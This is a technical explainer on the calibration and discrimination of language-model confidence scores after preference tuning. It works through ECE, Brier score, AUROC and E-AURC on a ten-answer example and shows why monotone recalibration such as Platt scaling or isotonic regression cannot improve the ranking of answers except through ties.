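# Calibration versus discrimination: what can be repaired in a language model's confidence after preference tuning

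## Two ways to judge a confidence score

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Researchers judge such scores by two properties. Calibration is how closely the scores match the observed share of right answers, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their numerical scale. A score can have either property without the other. The difference matters because the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can damage both, while the simplest repair, rescaling the numbers, leaves the ranking unchanged.

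That training has stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. Developers then usually train it further on example conversations and follow with preference tuning, in which people, or another model, compare answers and the training pushes the model toward the kind that wins. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the compared pairs themselves. Neither procedure checks whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and developers seldom publish the figure afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense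 (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports for nine releases, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration measurement. (They offer this as an illustration and not as a complete survey.)

### Where the score comes from

At each step a language model computes a raw number, the logit $z_k$, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

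$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. A longer answer has one probability per token, and their product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers commonly use the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$.

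A second route is to ask the model about its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models at Anthropic propose an answer, then put that answer back into the prompt and asked whether it was true or false. The self-evaluation confidence, which they named P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" (or to "Yes", when the question is yes-or-no).

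The model can also state a confidence in its text. This verbalized confidence may be a number, such as 85 out of 100, or a hedge such as "probably", which a second model then converts into a number. Finally, one can put the same question to the model $K$ times and count how many of the sampled answers $a_i$ match the most common answer $\hat{a}$. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this agreement score as

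$$SC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

With two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1, so it is a coarse score until $K$ grows.

These routes give different numbers for the same answer, and even a single route can, depending on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open instruction-tuned models and four question-answering datasets, held every answer and therefore its correctness fixed, and computed the answer's geometric-mean token probability after different preceding texts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had produced the answer. "The model's confidence" is therefore shorthand for one score obtained in one way, and calibration and discrimination are properties of that score.

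### Measuring calibration

The table lists ten answers sorted by confidence. In each row, the last column gives the accuracy of all answers from the top of the table down to that row.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 100% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 100% |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 67% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 75% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 80% |
| 6 | 0.88 | wrong | 67% |
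| 7 | 0.85 | right | 71% |
| 8 | 0.80 | wrong | 63% |
| 9 | 0.75 | right | 67% |
| 10 | 0.70 | wrong | 60% |

The mean confidence is 0.877 and six of the ten answers are right, so on average the scores are 0.277 too high.

The definition that most later work uses comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true answer and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The score is perfectly calibrated if

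$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Practitioners cannot check calibration directly on a finite sample, because few answers share exactly the same confidence. They group the answers into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, overconfidence below it and underconfidence above it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, which matters when nearly all the answers have confidence near the top of the scale.

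Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $acc$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $conf$ their mean confidence. Apply ten bins of equal width to the example, each including its upper edge. The top bin holds four answers with mean confidence 0.9725 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.2225. The next holds three (gap 0.21), the next two (gap 0.275), and the last holds only the answer at 0.70, which is wrong (gap 0.70). Weighted by bin size:

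$$0.4 \times 0.2225 + 0.3 \times 0.21 + 0.2 \times 0.275 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.277$$

This equals the average excess found above because every bin errs in the same direction.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equally many answers in each. On this tiny example, that rule puts each answer in its own bin and raises ECE to 0.393, although no score has changed. With thousands of answers the effect is smaller but does not disappear. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), an evaluation on medical exam questions and case descriptions, reports that several models often give probabilities exactly on a bin edge, as 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 are here, so ECE can also depend on which bin those answers are assigned to. The problem is not always large. When Kim and Kang switched between ECE estimators, the measured gap between two kinds of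 confidence changed by 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the text before the answer.

A different weakness matters more for what follows. Give every one of the ten answers a confidence of 0.60 and ECE drops to zero, although the score now carries no information about any single answer. The Brier score, the mean squared distance between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does not reward this trick so generously:

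$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability of being right, which makes the measure a proper scoring rule. The ten answers score 0.294, which is worse than using the same confidence for every answer: a constant 0.50 would score 0.25, and a constant 0.60 would score 0.24.

The Brier score combines both properties. As *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes, it splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. If $\pi(c)$ is the share of right answers among those with confidence $c$, then

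$$BS = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - \pi(c))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(c)(1 - \pi(c))\bigr]$$

The first term is zero for a calibrated score. The second shrinks as the score sorts answers into groups that are almost all right or almost all wrong. For the constant score of 0.60, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24. A reader can't tell from a bad Brier score alone which term is responsible.

### Measuring discrimination

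AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win. With $n_+$ right answers scoring $s_i^+$ and $n_-$ wrong answers scoring $s_j^-$, and with ties counting half,

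$$AUROC = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Bigr)$$

Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answers at 0.99 and 0.98 each outrank all four wrong ones, those at 0.95 and 0.90 each outrank three, the one at 0.85 outranks two and the one at 0.75 outranks one. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives 0.708.

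The name comes from a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as a threshold falls from 1 to 0. The true positive rate is the share of right answers with scores at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the same share for wrong answers. Each time the threshold passes a right answer, the curve rises by 1/6, and each time it passes a wrong one, the curve moves right by 1/4. The area under the curve therefore consists of one column per wrong answer, each 1/4 wide and as high as the share of right answers that score above that wrong answer. The heights are 2/6, 4/6, 5/6 and 6/6, and their average, which equals the area, is again 17/24.

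AUROC treats all thresholds alike. The accuracy-coverage curve shows what happens at each one, as the last column of the table does. If $y_{(i)}$ is the outcome of the $i$-th most confident answer, the accuracy on the top $k$ is

$$acc(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}$$

Keeping the five most confident answers gives 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for all ten. A perfect ranking would stay at 100% through the sixth answer, then fall gradually to 60%. E-AURC is the area between the perfect and actual accuracy curves, and lower is better. Here the perfect curve averages 0.887 and the actual one 0.749, so E-AURC is 0.138, while a random order would give 0.287 on average. (Some papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve.) E-AURC uses the gap from the perfect curve because a more accurate model has a higher curve even when its confidence is uninformative.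 In most comparisons, AUROC and curve-based measures put methods in nearly the same order. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) cites rank correlations of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98 on three question-answering datasets between AUROC and a measure based on rejecting low-confidence answers.

Both measures need enough mistakes to rank. In the example, swapping the answers at 0.98 and 0.97 would lower AUROC by 0.042. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers. The ten-answer example would not meet that requirement, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not meet it on one set of exam questions because they made too few errors.

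### Why one property does not imply the other

The constant score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the ten confidences from the table are reassigned so that the six right answers get the six highest, the AUROC is 1. The mean confidence is still 0.877 against an accuracy of 0.60, and ECE, in the same ten bins, is 0.299, slightly worse than before. Only a score that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one is perfect on both measures. Any calibrated group at, say, 0.7 contains 30% wrong answers tied with right ones, and those ties lower AUROC.

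Actual models show the same split. On the rheumatology questions, a model named Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, so its confidence scores ranked answers well but were much too high. The experiment by Kim and Kang is cleaner because it compares scores on identical answers. Averaged over their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the token probability had an ECE of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the prompt that had produced the answer, but the AUROCs were 0.568 and 0.757. The errors also mostly ran in opposite directions, since the first score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations and the second was too high in all of them. The verbalized number had the worst ECE of the three, 0.433, but its AUROC of 0.702 was far better than that of the bare-question probability.

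Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison across models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 open and closed models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. Each model wrote a short analysis, picked an option, stated a confidence from 0 to 100 and was free to hedge in words. They took up to three scores from each response: the token probability (where the provider exposes it), the stated number, and a rating of the hedging by a separate model, Llama 4 Maverick. For each score, they computed ECE and AUROC and compared how the two measures ranked the models, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They describe the correlation as "generally low or even close to zero",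 and it was lowest for the hedging score.

Their results for single models support this for hedging. Phi-4-reasoning was better calibrated than GPT-4.1-nano (ECE 0.064 versus 0.252) but worse at discrimination (AUROC 0.601 versus 0.781). Within the Qwen3 family, in non-reasoning mode, ECE improved with every increase in size, from 0.356 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.218 at 32 billion, while AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.705. Part of the fall in AUROC is an artifact. The smallest models often ignored the requested format, and the rating model gave those responses low confidence. Most of them were wrong anyway, which inflated the smallest models' AUROC. The analysis also excluded an average of 17% of responses because the software could not extract an answer or a confidence.

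For the stated numbers, "low" seems too strong. Gemma-2b-it (ECE 0.767, AUROC 0.504) and Mistral-7B v0.1 (0.677, 0.495) do badly on both measures, while Grok-3-beta (0.081, 0.790) and the reasoning mode of Qwen3-30B-A3B (0.068, 0.794) do well on both. There are exceptions, again including Phi-4-reasoning, but the two measures do improve together. Accuracy probably explains much of this. If most models state high confidence whatever the question, ECE is roughly that confidence minus accuracy, so it falls as models get more answers right, and more accurate models also tend to rank better. This correlation across models gives no reason to expect that correcting the scale of one model's confidence would improve its ranking.

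### Which decisions need which property

Calibration matters when a decision compares the number with something outside the set of answers, such as a fixed threshold or a cost. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes exam rules of this type: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. An answer with true probability $q$ of being right then earns on average

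$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. The rule works if the score equals $q$. Set $t = 0.9$, so that a mistake costs 9 points, and apply it to the ten answers. Four have confidence above 0.9, and if their scores were accurate the expected total would be 3.89 − 9 × 0.11 = 2.90 points. Three are right and one is wrong, so the actual total is 3 − 9 = −6. Declining all ten questions would have scored 0.

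*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a system a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t - 1$ for abstaining, which it does whenever its stated confidence $p$ is below a threshold $t$. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is $1 - (1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong, which is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier penalty. For a given accuracy, a lower Brier score therefore means a higher average reward when the user's threshold isn't known in advance.

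A model may not act on its confidence score even when the score is usable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the announced penalty for mistakes and found that models' stated confidence stayed flat, as it should, but that they failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice. Applying an optimal decision rule to the stated confidence would have scored higher than the models' decisions did, especially at high penalties.

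Only discrimination matters when a decision just compares answers with one another. Suppose a reviewer has time to check five of the ten answers. Checking the five with the lowest confidence catches three of the four errors, while checking five at random would catch two on average. The inflated scale does no harm, because subtracting 0.3 from every score would send the same five to the reviewer. Del and colleagues chose AUROC over ECE and the Brier score because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between samples is not a probability of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead call ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. They have in mind people and automated agents that read one answer at a time and must decide whether to trust it. They are right about that case, but a review queue only needs a ranking.

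A team with some labeled answers can choose a threshold without calibrating the score. It looks for the cutoff at which the answers it keeps are accurate enough. In the example, a cutoff of 0.90 gives 80% accuracy. The 0.90 only marks a position in the ranking, so the team has to find the cutoff again whenever the scale shifts. This method also can't improve the ranking. No cutoff in the table that keeps more than two answers gives more than 80% accuracy, so a team that needs 90% accuracy on half of its answers needs a score that ranks them better.

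## Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

A team that needs 90% accuracy on half of its answers might try recalibration first, because it doesn't require retraining the model. The team collects answers whose correctness it knows, fits a function $g$ that turns each raw score $s$ into a better calibrated score $g(s)$, and applies $g$ to the scores of new answers. Neither the model nor its answers change. If $g$ is strictly increasing, a higher raw score always becomes a higher new score, so the answers keep their order and every measure of ranking stays the same.

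### The proof

Take any two answers with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$. For a strictly increasing $g$,

$$s_i > s_j \Rightarrow g(s_i) > g(s_j), \qquad s_i = s_j \Rightarrow g(s_i) = g(s_j), \qquad s_i < s_j \Rightarrow g(s_i) < g(s_j)$$

A strictly increasing rescaling preserves whether one score is higher than, lower than or equal to another. AUROC depends only on this comparison for each pair of one right and one wrong answer, so it stays the same.

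The accuracy-coverage curve depends only on the outcomes, ordered from the most to the least confident answer. The map does not change this order, so $acc(k)$ is the same for every $k$, and so is E-AURC. Every cutoff $\tau$ on the old scale also has a matching cutoff $g(\tau)$ on the new scale that keeps the same answers, because $s \ge \tau$ exactly when $g(s) \ge g(\tau)$.

The proof assumes that $g$ takes only the score as input. A function that also takes the question's topic can give different new scores to two answers with the same raw score, and can therefore change the ranking. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. If $g$ moves scores close together, rounding can create ties.

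### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a s + b))}$$

Platt scaling fits $a$ and $b$ by minimizing the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the new score assigns to the actual outcome. If $a$ is positive, $g$ is strictly increasing and the proof applies. The fitted $a$ is negative only if the wrong answers in the fitting data have a higher mean score than the right ones. Platt scaling then reverses the ranking and changes the AUROC from $A$ to $1 - A$.

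Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence when the model chooses between two options. With more options, the rescaled top probability depends on the other options' probabilities as well, so the ranking can change. The next section discusses this exception.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Sort the answers by raw score, lowest first, and write $y_i$ for the outcomes, again 1 or 0. The method finds new scores $r_i$ that solve

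$$\min_{r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n$$

The constraint uses $\le$ rather than $<$, so neighbouring answers may end up with the same score. The standard way to solve the constrained problem is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) traces to Ayer, Miles and Kruskal. It starts with each outcome as its own score. Wherever a score is higher than the next, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating until no score is higher than the one after it.

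For the ten answers in the earlier table, the outcomes from lowest to highest confidence are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The leading 0 can stay. The next four outcomes form two pairs of a 1 followed by a 0, and each pair averages 0.5. In the run 1, 1, 0, the last two values average 0.5, which is below the 1 before them, so all three become 0.667. The two final 1s stay. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) gives the same solution as a formula,

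$$r_k = \min_{j \ge k}\ \max_{i \le k}\ \bar{y}_{i:j}$$

where $\bar{y}_{i:j}$ is the mean outcome from position $i$ to position $j$. For the answer at 0.95, which is seventh from the bottom, the inner maximum is 1 for $j=7$, 0.667 for $j=8$, 0.75 for $j=9$ and 0.8 for $j=10$. The smallest of these is 0.667, as before.

| Answer | Outcome | Raw score | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
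| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.667 |
| 4 | right | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.667 |
| 5 | right | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.667 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 7 | right | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 9 | right | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.167 |
| AUROC | | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.792 |
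| Top-five accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Platt scaling (here with $a \approx 7.49$ and $b \approx -6.13$) lowers the mean confidence from 0.877 to 0.60, the actual accuracy, and leaves AUROC at 0.708. This helps with decisions that use a fixed threshold. Under the exam rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with a threshold of 0.9, the model gets −6 with its raw confidence. After Platt scaling, its confidence never exceeds 0.9, so it declines every question and gets 0. After isotonic regression, it answers only the two questions it is most confident about and gets 2.

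That improvement on the fitting data is guaranteed only in the sense that isotonic regression does not make the scores worse there. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, for any fixed trade-off between accepting a wrong case and rejecting a right one, isotonic regression never raises the total cost of these mistakes on the data used to fit it. It should not raise squared error on that data either because, as *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) points out, leaving every score unchanged is a non-decreasing map, so the fit could have chosen it.

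### What ties can do

Isotonic regression raised AUROC from 0.708 to 0.792. This is consistent with the proof because the fitted function is non-decreasing rather than strictly increasing. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it gives some of them the same score, and AUROC counts a tie between a correct and an incorrect answer as half.

The size of the effect follows directly from the definition of AUROC. Suppose a non-decreasing map ties $m$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and that the raw score had ordered a share $q$ of those pairs correctly. Before the map they contributed $qm$ to the count, and afterwards they contribute $m/2$. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers in total,

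$$\Delta AUROC = \frac{m}{n_+ n_-}\left(\frac{1}{2} - q\right)$$

So AUROC rises only if the map ties pairs of correct and incorrect answers that the raw score had ordered worse than chance. In the example, the group at 0.667 contains two correct–incorrect pairs, both originally in the wrong order, and the group at 0.5 contains four, one of them originally in the right order. That makes $m = 6$ and $q = 1/6$, and the gain is $\frac{6}{24} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.083$. The top-five accuracy stays at 80% because the group at 0.667 ends at the fifth answer, but the new scores do not rank the answers within that group.

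Ties can also make a ranking less useful. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin. With the ten equal-width bins used earlier for ECE, it would tie the top four answers at 0.75. Two of the three right-wrong pairs in that bin were in the right order, and a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the three pairs now count as 1.5 instead of 2. Tying the two answers that had scored 0.75 and 0.80 adds the lost half back, so AUROC stays at 0.708. But a team that keeps only two answers now has to pick them at random from the top four, and its expected accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

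The ROC curve shows the limit on what ties can gain. Each corner of the curve corresponds to a cutoff on the score. A non-decreasing map can remove cutoffs by tying answers, but it can't create new ones. When it ties a group of answers, it replaces that stretch of the curve with a straight line between the stretch's two ends. The new curve therefore can't rise above the old curve's convex hull, the shape a string would take if stretched tightly over the top of the curve.

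Isotonic regression reaches this ceiling on the data used to fit it. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that the ROC curve of the fitted scores is exactly the convex hull of the original one. For the ten answers, the hull passes through the points (0, 0), (0, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1) and (1, 1), with the false positive rate first. The area under it is

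$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{6} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 1 = \frac{19}{24} = 0.792$$

No non-decreasing function of these ten scores can do better on these ten answers.

The results also look better on the fitting data than they will on new answers, whose mistakes will fall in different places. Isotonic regression chose its groups after seeing which answers were right, and Berta and colleagues prove that its calibration error on the fitting data is zero whatever the quality of the score. The hull always contains the diagonal, so even a randomly assigned score would have an AUROC of at least 0.5 after the fit, and usually more. The extreme groups are the riskiest. Here, two right answers were enough to produce a confidence of 1, and if a new answer in that range is wrong, the cross-entropy is infinite. Berta and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the group averages. For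 instance, adding one imaginary right and one imaginary wrong answer to each group would turn 1, 0.667, 0.5 and 0 into 0.75, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33.

Requiring the function never to decrease does limit the overfitting. Berta and colleagues calibrated a logistic regression on two classes of the Covertype dataset, once with isotonic regression and once with a binning method that could assign any value to any bin. As the number of bins grew, the binning method kept improving on the calibration set but got worse on the test set. Isotonic regression stopped adding groups at about the point where its test cross-entropy was lowest.

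### A proposition that ignores ties

Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, states the invariance result more broadly than it holds. His Proposition 1 is that any monotone non-decreasing map leaves AUROC unchanged. The proof correctly notes that if one score is higher than another, its new value is at least as high, and then concludes that every pair keeps its order. "At least as high" allows ties, though. A map that sends every score to 0.6 is non-decreasing, and it turns any AUROC into 0.5. The proposition becomes true if "non-decreasing" is replaced with "strictly increasing", and the same correction applies to a sentence in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), by Rabanser and Papernot, which treats isotonic regression and histogram binning as order-preserving. (A few paragraphs later they advise against histogram binning because it destroys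 the order within each bin.)

Manokhin's own measurements show this exception. They come from a comparison of 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tabular problems, with five train-test splits per problem. One of the calibrators is Venn-Abers, a relative of isotonic regression that repeats the fit for each new case, once assuming each possible outcome. The table gives the mean change after Venn-Abers calibration for three decision-tree classifiers.

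| Classifier | Change in calibration statistic | Change in Brier score | Change in AUROC | Share of splits where AUROC rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −32.4% | +2.2% | −0.6% | 16.0% |
| XGBoost | −85.6% | −5.0% | −0.6% | 25.3% |
| LightGBM | −77.2% | −1.5% | −0.7% | 20.0% |

The calibration statistic, Spiegelhalter's $|Z|$, mostly tests whether the average predicted probability matches the observed rate, and lower is better. The AUROC columns would be zero if the proposition held as stated, and they probably aren't because of ties. Ties usually lower AUROC slightly on test data, whereas isotonic regression cannot lower it on the fitting data. The losses are small next to the improvement in XGBoost's calibration, so Manokhin's practical advice to get the discrimination in training and correct the calibration afterwards still holds. CatBoost was already fairly well calibrated, and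 recalibration worsened its Brier score.

### The part of the Brier score that moves

The Brier score improved under both methods, and a decomposition shows where the improvement came from. Manokhin traces it to Allan Murphy's 1973 paper in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*, and weather forecasters have used it for decades. Put all answers that share a score $p_k$ into group $k$. Let $w_k$ be the group's share of all answers, $\pi_k$ its accuracy and $\bar{\pi}$ the accuracy over all groups. Then $BS = REL - RES + UNC$, with

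$$REL = \sum_k w_k (p_k - \pi_k)^2, \qquad RES = \sum_k w_k (\pi_k - \bar{\pi})^2, \qquad UNC = \bar{\pi} - \bar{\pi}^2$$

Reliability (REL) is the calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on how often the model is right. Refinement, from the earlier two-part split, is uncertainty minus resolution.

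A strictly increasing map leaves the groups intact, because two answers have the same new score exactly when they had the same old score. So $w_k$, $\pi_k$ and $\bar{\pi}$ stay the same, and only $p_k$ can change. This kind of recalibration changes only the reliability term. The best possible map sets $p_k = \pi_k$, which makes that term zero.

The ten raw scores are all different, so each answer would be its own group and the decomposition would be uninformative. To get larger groups, we use the four that isotonic regression found and give each its mean raw score: 0.985, 0.94, 0.82 and 0.70.

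| Scores | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means of the raw scores | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.279 |
| Group accuracies (isotonic regression) | 0 | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.167 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Recalibrating the group means removes the whole 0.112 reliability term and leaves the other columns unchanged. The constant score is as reliable as the isotonic one but has no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.073 higher. The original ten scores have a Brier score of 0.294, which averaging within groups lowered to 0.279. The decomposition is exact only when every answer in a group has the same score, which people often overlook when they apply it to bins.

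Resolution is close to discrimination but ignores the direction of the ranking. A score of 0.1 for every right answer and 0.9 for every wrong one has the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0. Merging groups also can never raise resolution, whereas the ties above raised AUROC. For ordinary scores, which rank right answers above wrong ones more often than not, resolution and AUROC usually agree. Manokhin's rankings of 21 classifiers by resolution and by AUROC had a correlation of 0.948.

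Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Berta and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Jochen Bröcker that this is true of every proper scoring rule. So a lower cross-entropy after rescaling is not evidence of a better ranking.

### The distance to a perfect ranking

The accuracy-coverage curve allows a more direct accounting, which Rabanser and Papernot worked out for models that can decline to answer. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy when it answers everything, and let the coverage $c$ be the share of questions it answers. A ranking that put every right answer ahead of every wrong one would give the accuracy

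$$\overline{acc}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this value minus the model's actual accuracy at coverage $c$. In the ten-answer example, the gap is 0.2 when the model answers five questions and 0.333 when it answers six. The area under $\Delta(c)$ over all coverages is E-AURC.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with the confidence score. Write $\eta(x)$ for the true probability that the model's answer to question $x$ is right. Let $A_c$ be the share $c$ of questions with the highest confidence scores, and $A_c^*$ the share $c$ with the highest $\eta$. Rabanser and Papernot define the ranking error as

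$$\varepsilon_{rank}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c]$$

which is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong questions. Adding and subtracting the first expectation gives an exact split:

$$\Delta(c) = \Bigl(\overline{acc}(a,c) - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^*]\Bigr) + \varepsilon_{rank}(c)$$

The part in brackets depends on the questions and the model's answers. The confidence score enters only through $A_c$, the set of questions it keeps. Since an order-preserving map keeps the same set at every coverage, it changes neither part. The split also shows that a wide gap doesn't prove the ranking is bad. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. The perfect curve is at 100% up to a coverage of 0.7. But no score could lift the accuracy above 70%, so the ranking error is zero.

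Their main theorem goes further and divides the gap among several causes:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{Bayes}(c) + \varepsilon_{approx}(c) + \varepsilon_{rank}(c)$$

The first term is the noise in the correct answers, and the second is how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier. With $n$ test questions there is also a sampling term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound also includes losses from imperfect training and from test data that differ from the training data. Because it is an upper bound, the measured terms need not add up to the gap, although the short proof in the main text uses an equals sign.

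The three-term decomposition can fail even as a bound. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question, and "yes" has a 10% chance of being right on each one. At 10% coverage, the perfect curve is at 1 and the model's accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. By the printed definitions, the noise term is 0.1 and the other two are zero, so the terms sum to only 0.1. The bound fails because $\varepsilon_{approx}$ compares the model's chance of being right with the chance that "yes" is right, and these are equal when the model always says "yes". The argument about rescaling uses only the exact two-part split, which does not depend on $\varepsilon_{approx}$.

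### Temperature scaling against ensembles

Rabanser and Papernot tested the argument on image classifiers. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For each network they compared four confidence scores: the probability of the chosen class, that probability after temperature scaling, the score from self-adaptive training (which relabels uncertain examples during training), and the average probability from an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

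On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks and left E-AURC largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both metrics slightly, and the ensembles reduced E-AURC the most. The ensemble of small networks reached an E-AURC of 0.065 and an ECE of 0.019. The comparison was repeated on StanfordCars, a dataset of photographs of 196 types of car. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that contains the same experiment, gives the full figures.

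| Network | Measure | Plain probability | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ECE | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| | E-AURC | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.159 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| | E-AURC | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| | E-AURC | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

The comparison is clearest for the small network, where temperature scaling and the ensemble both reach an ECE of 0.025. Judged on calibration alone, they are equal, and temperature scaling would be the better choice because it needs only one network. But the ensemble has a lower E-AURC, 0.159 against 0.177. For the ResNet-18, the ensemble lowers E-AURC by about a quarter, while temperature scaling lowers it by 0.001. Temperature scaling can change E-AURC here because there are 196 options rather than two.

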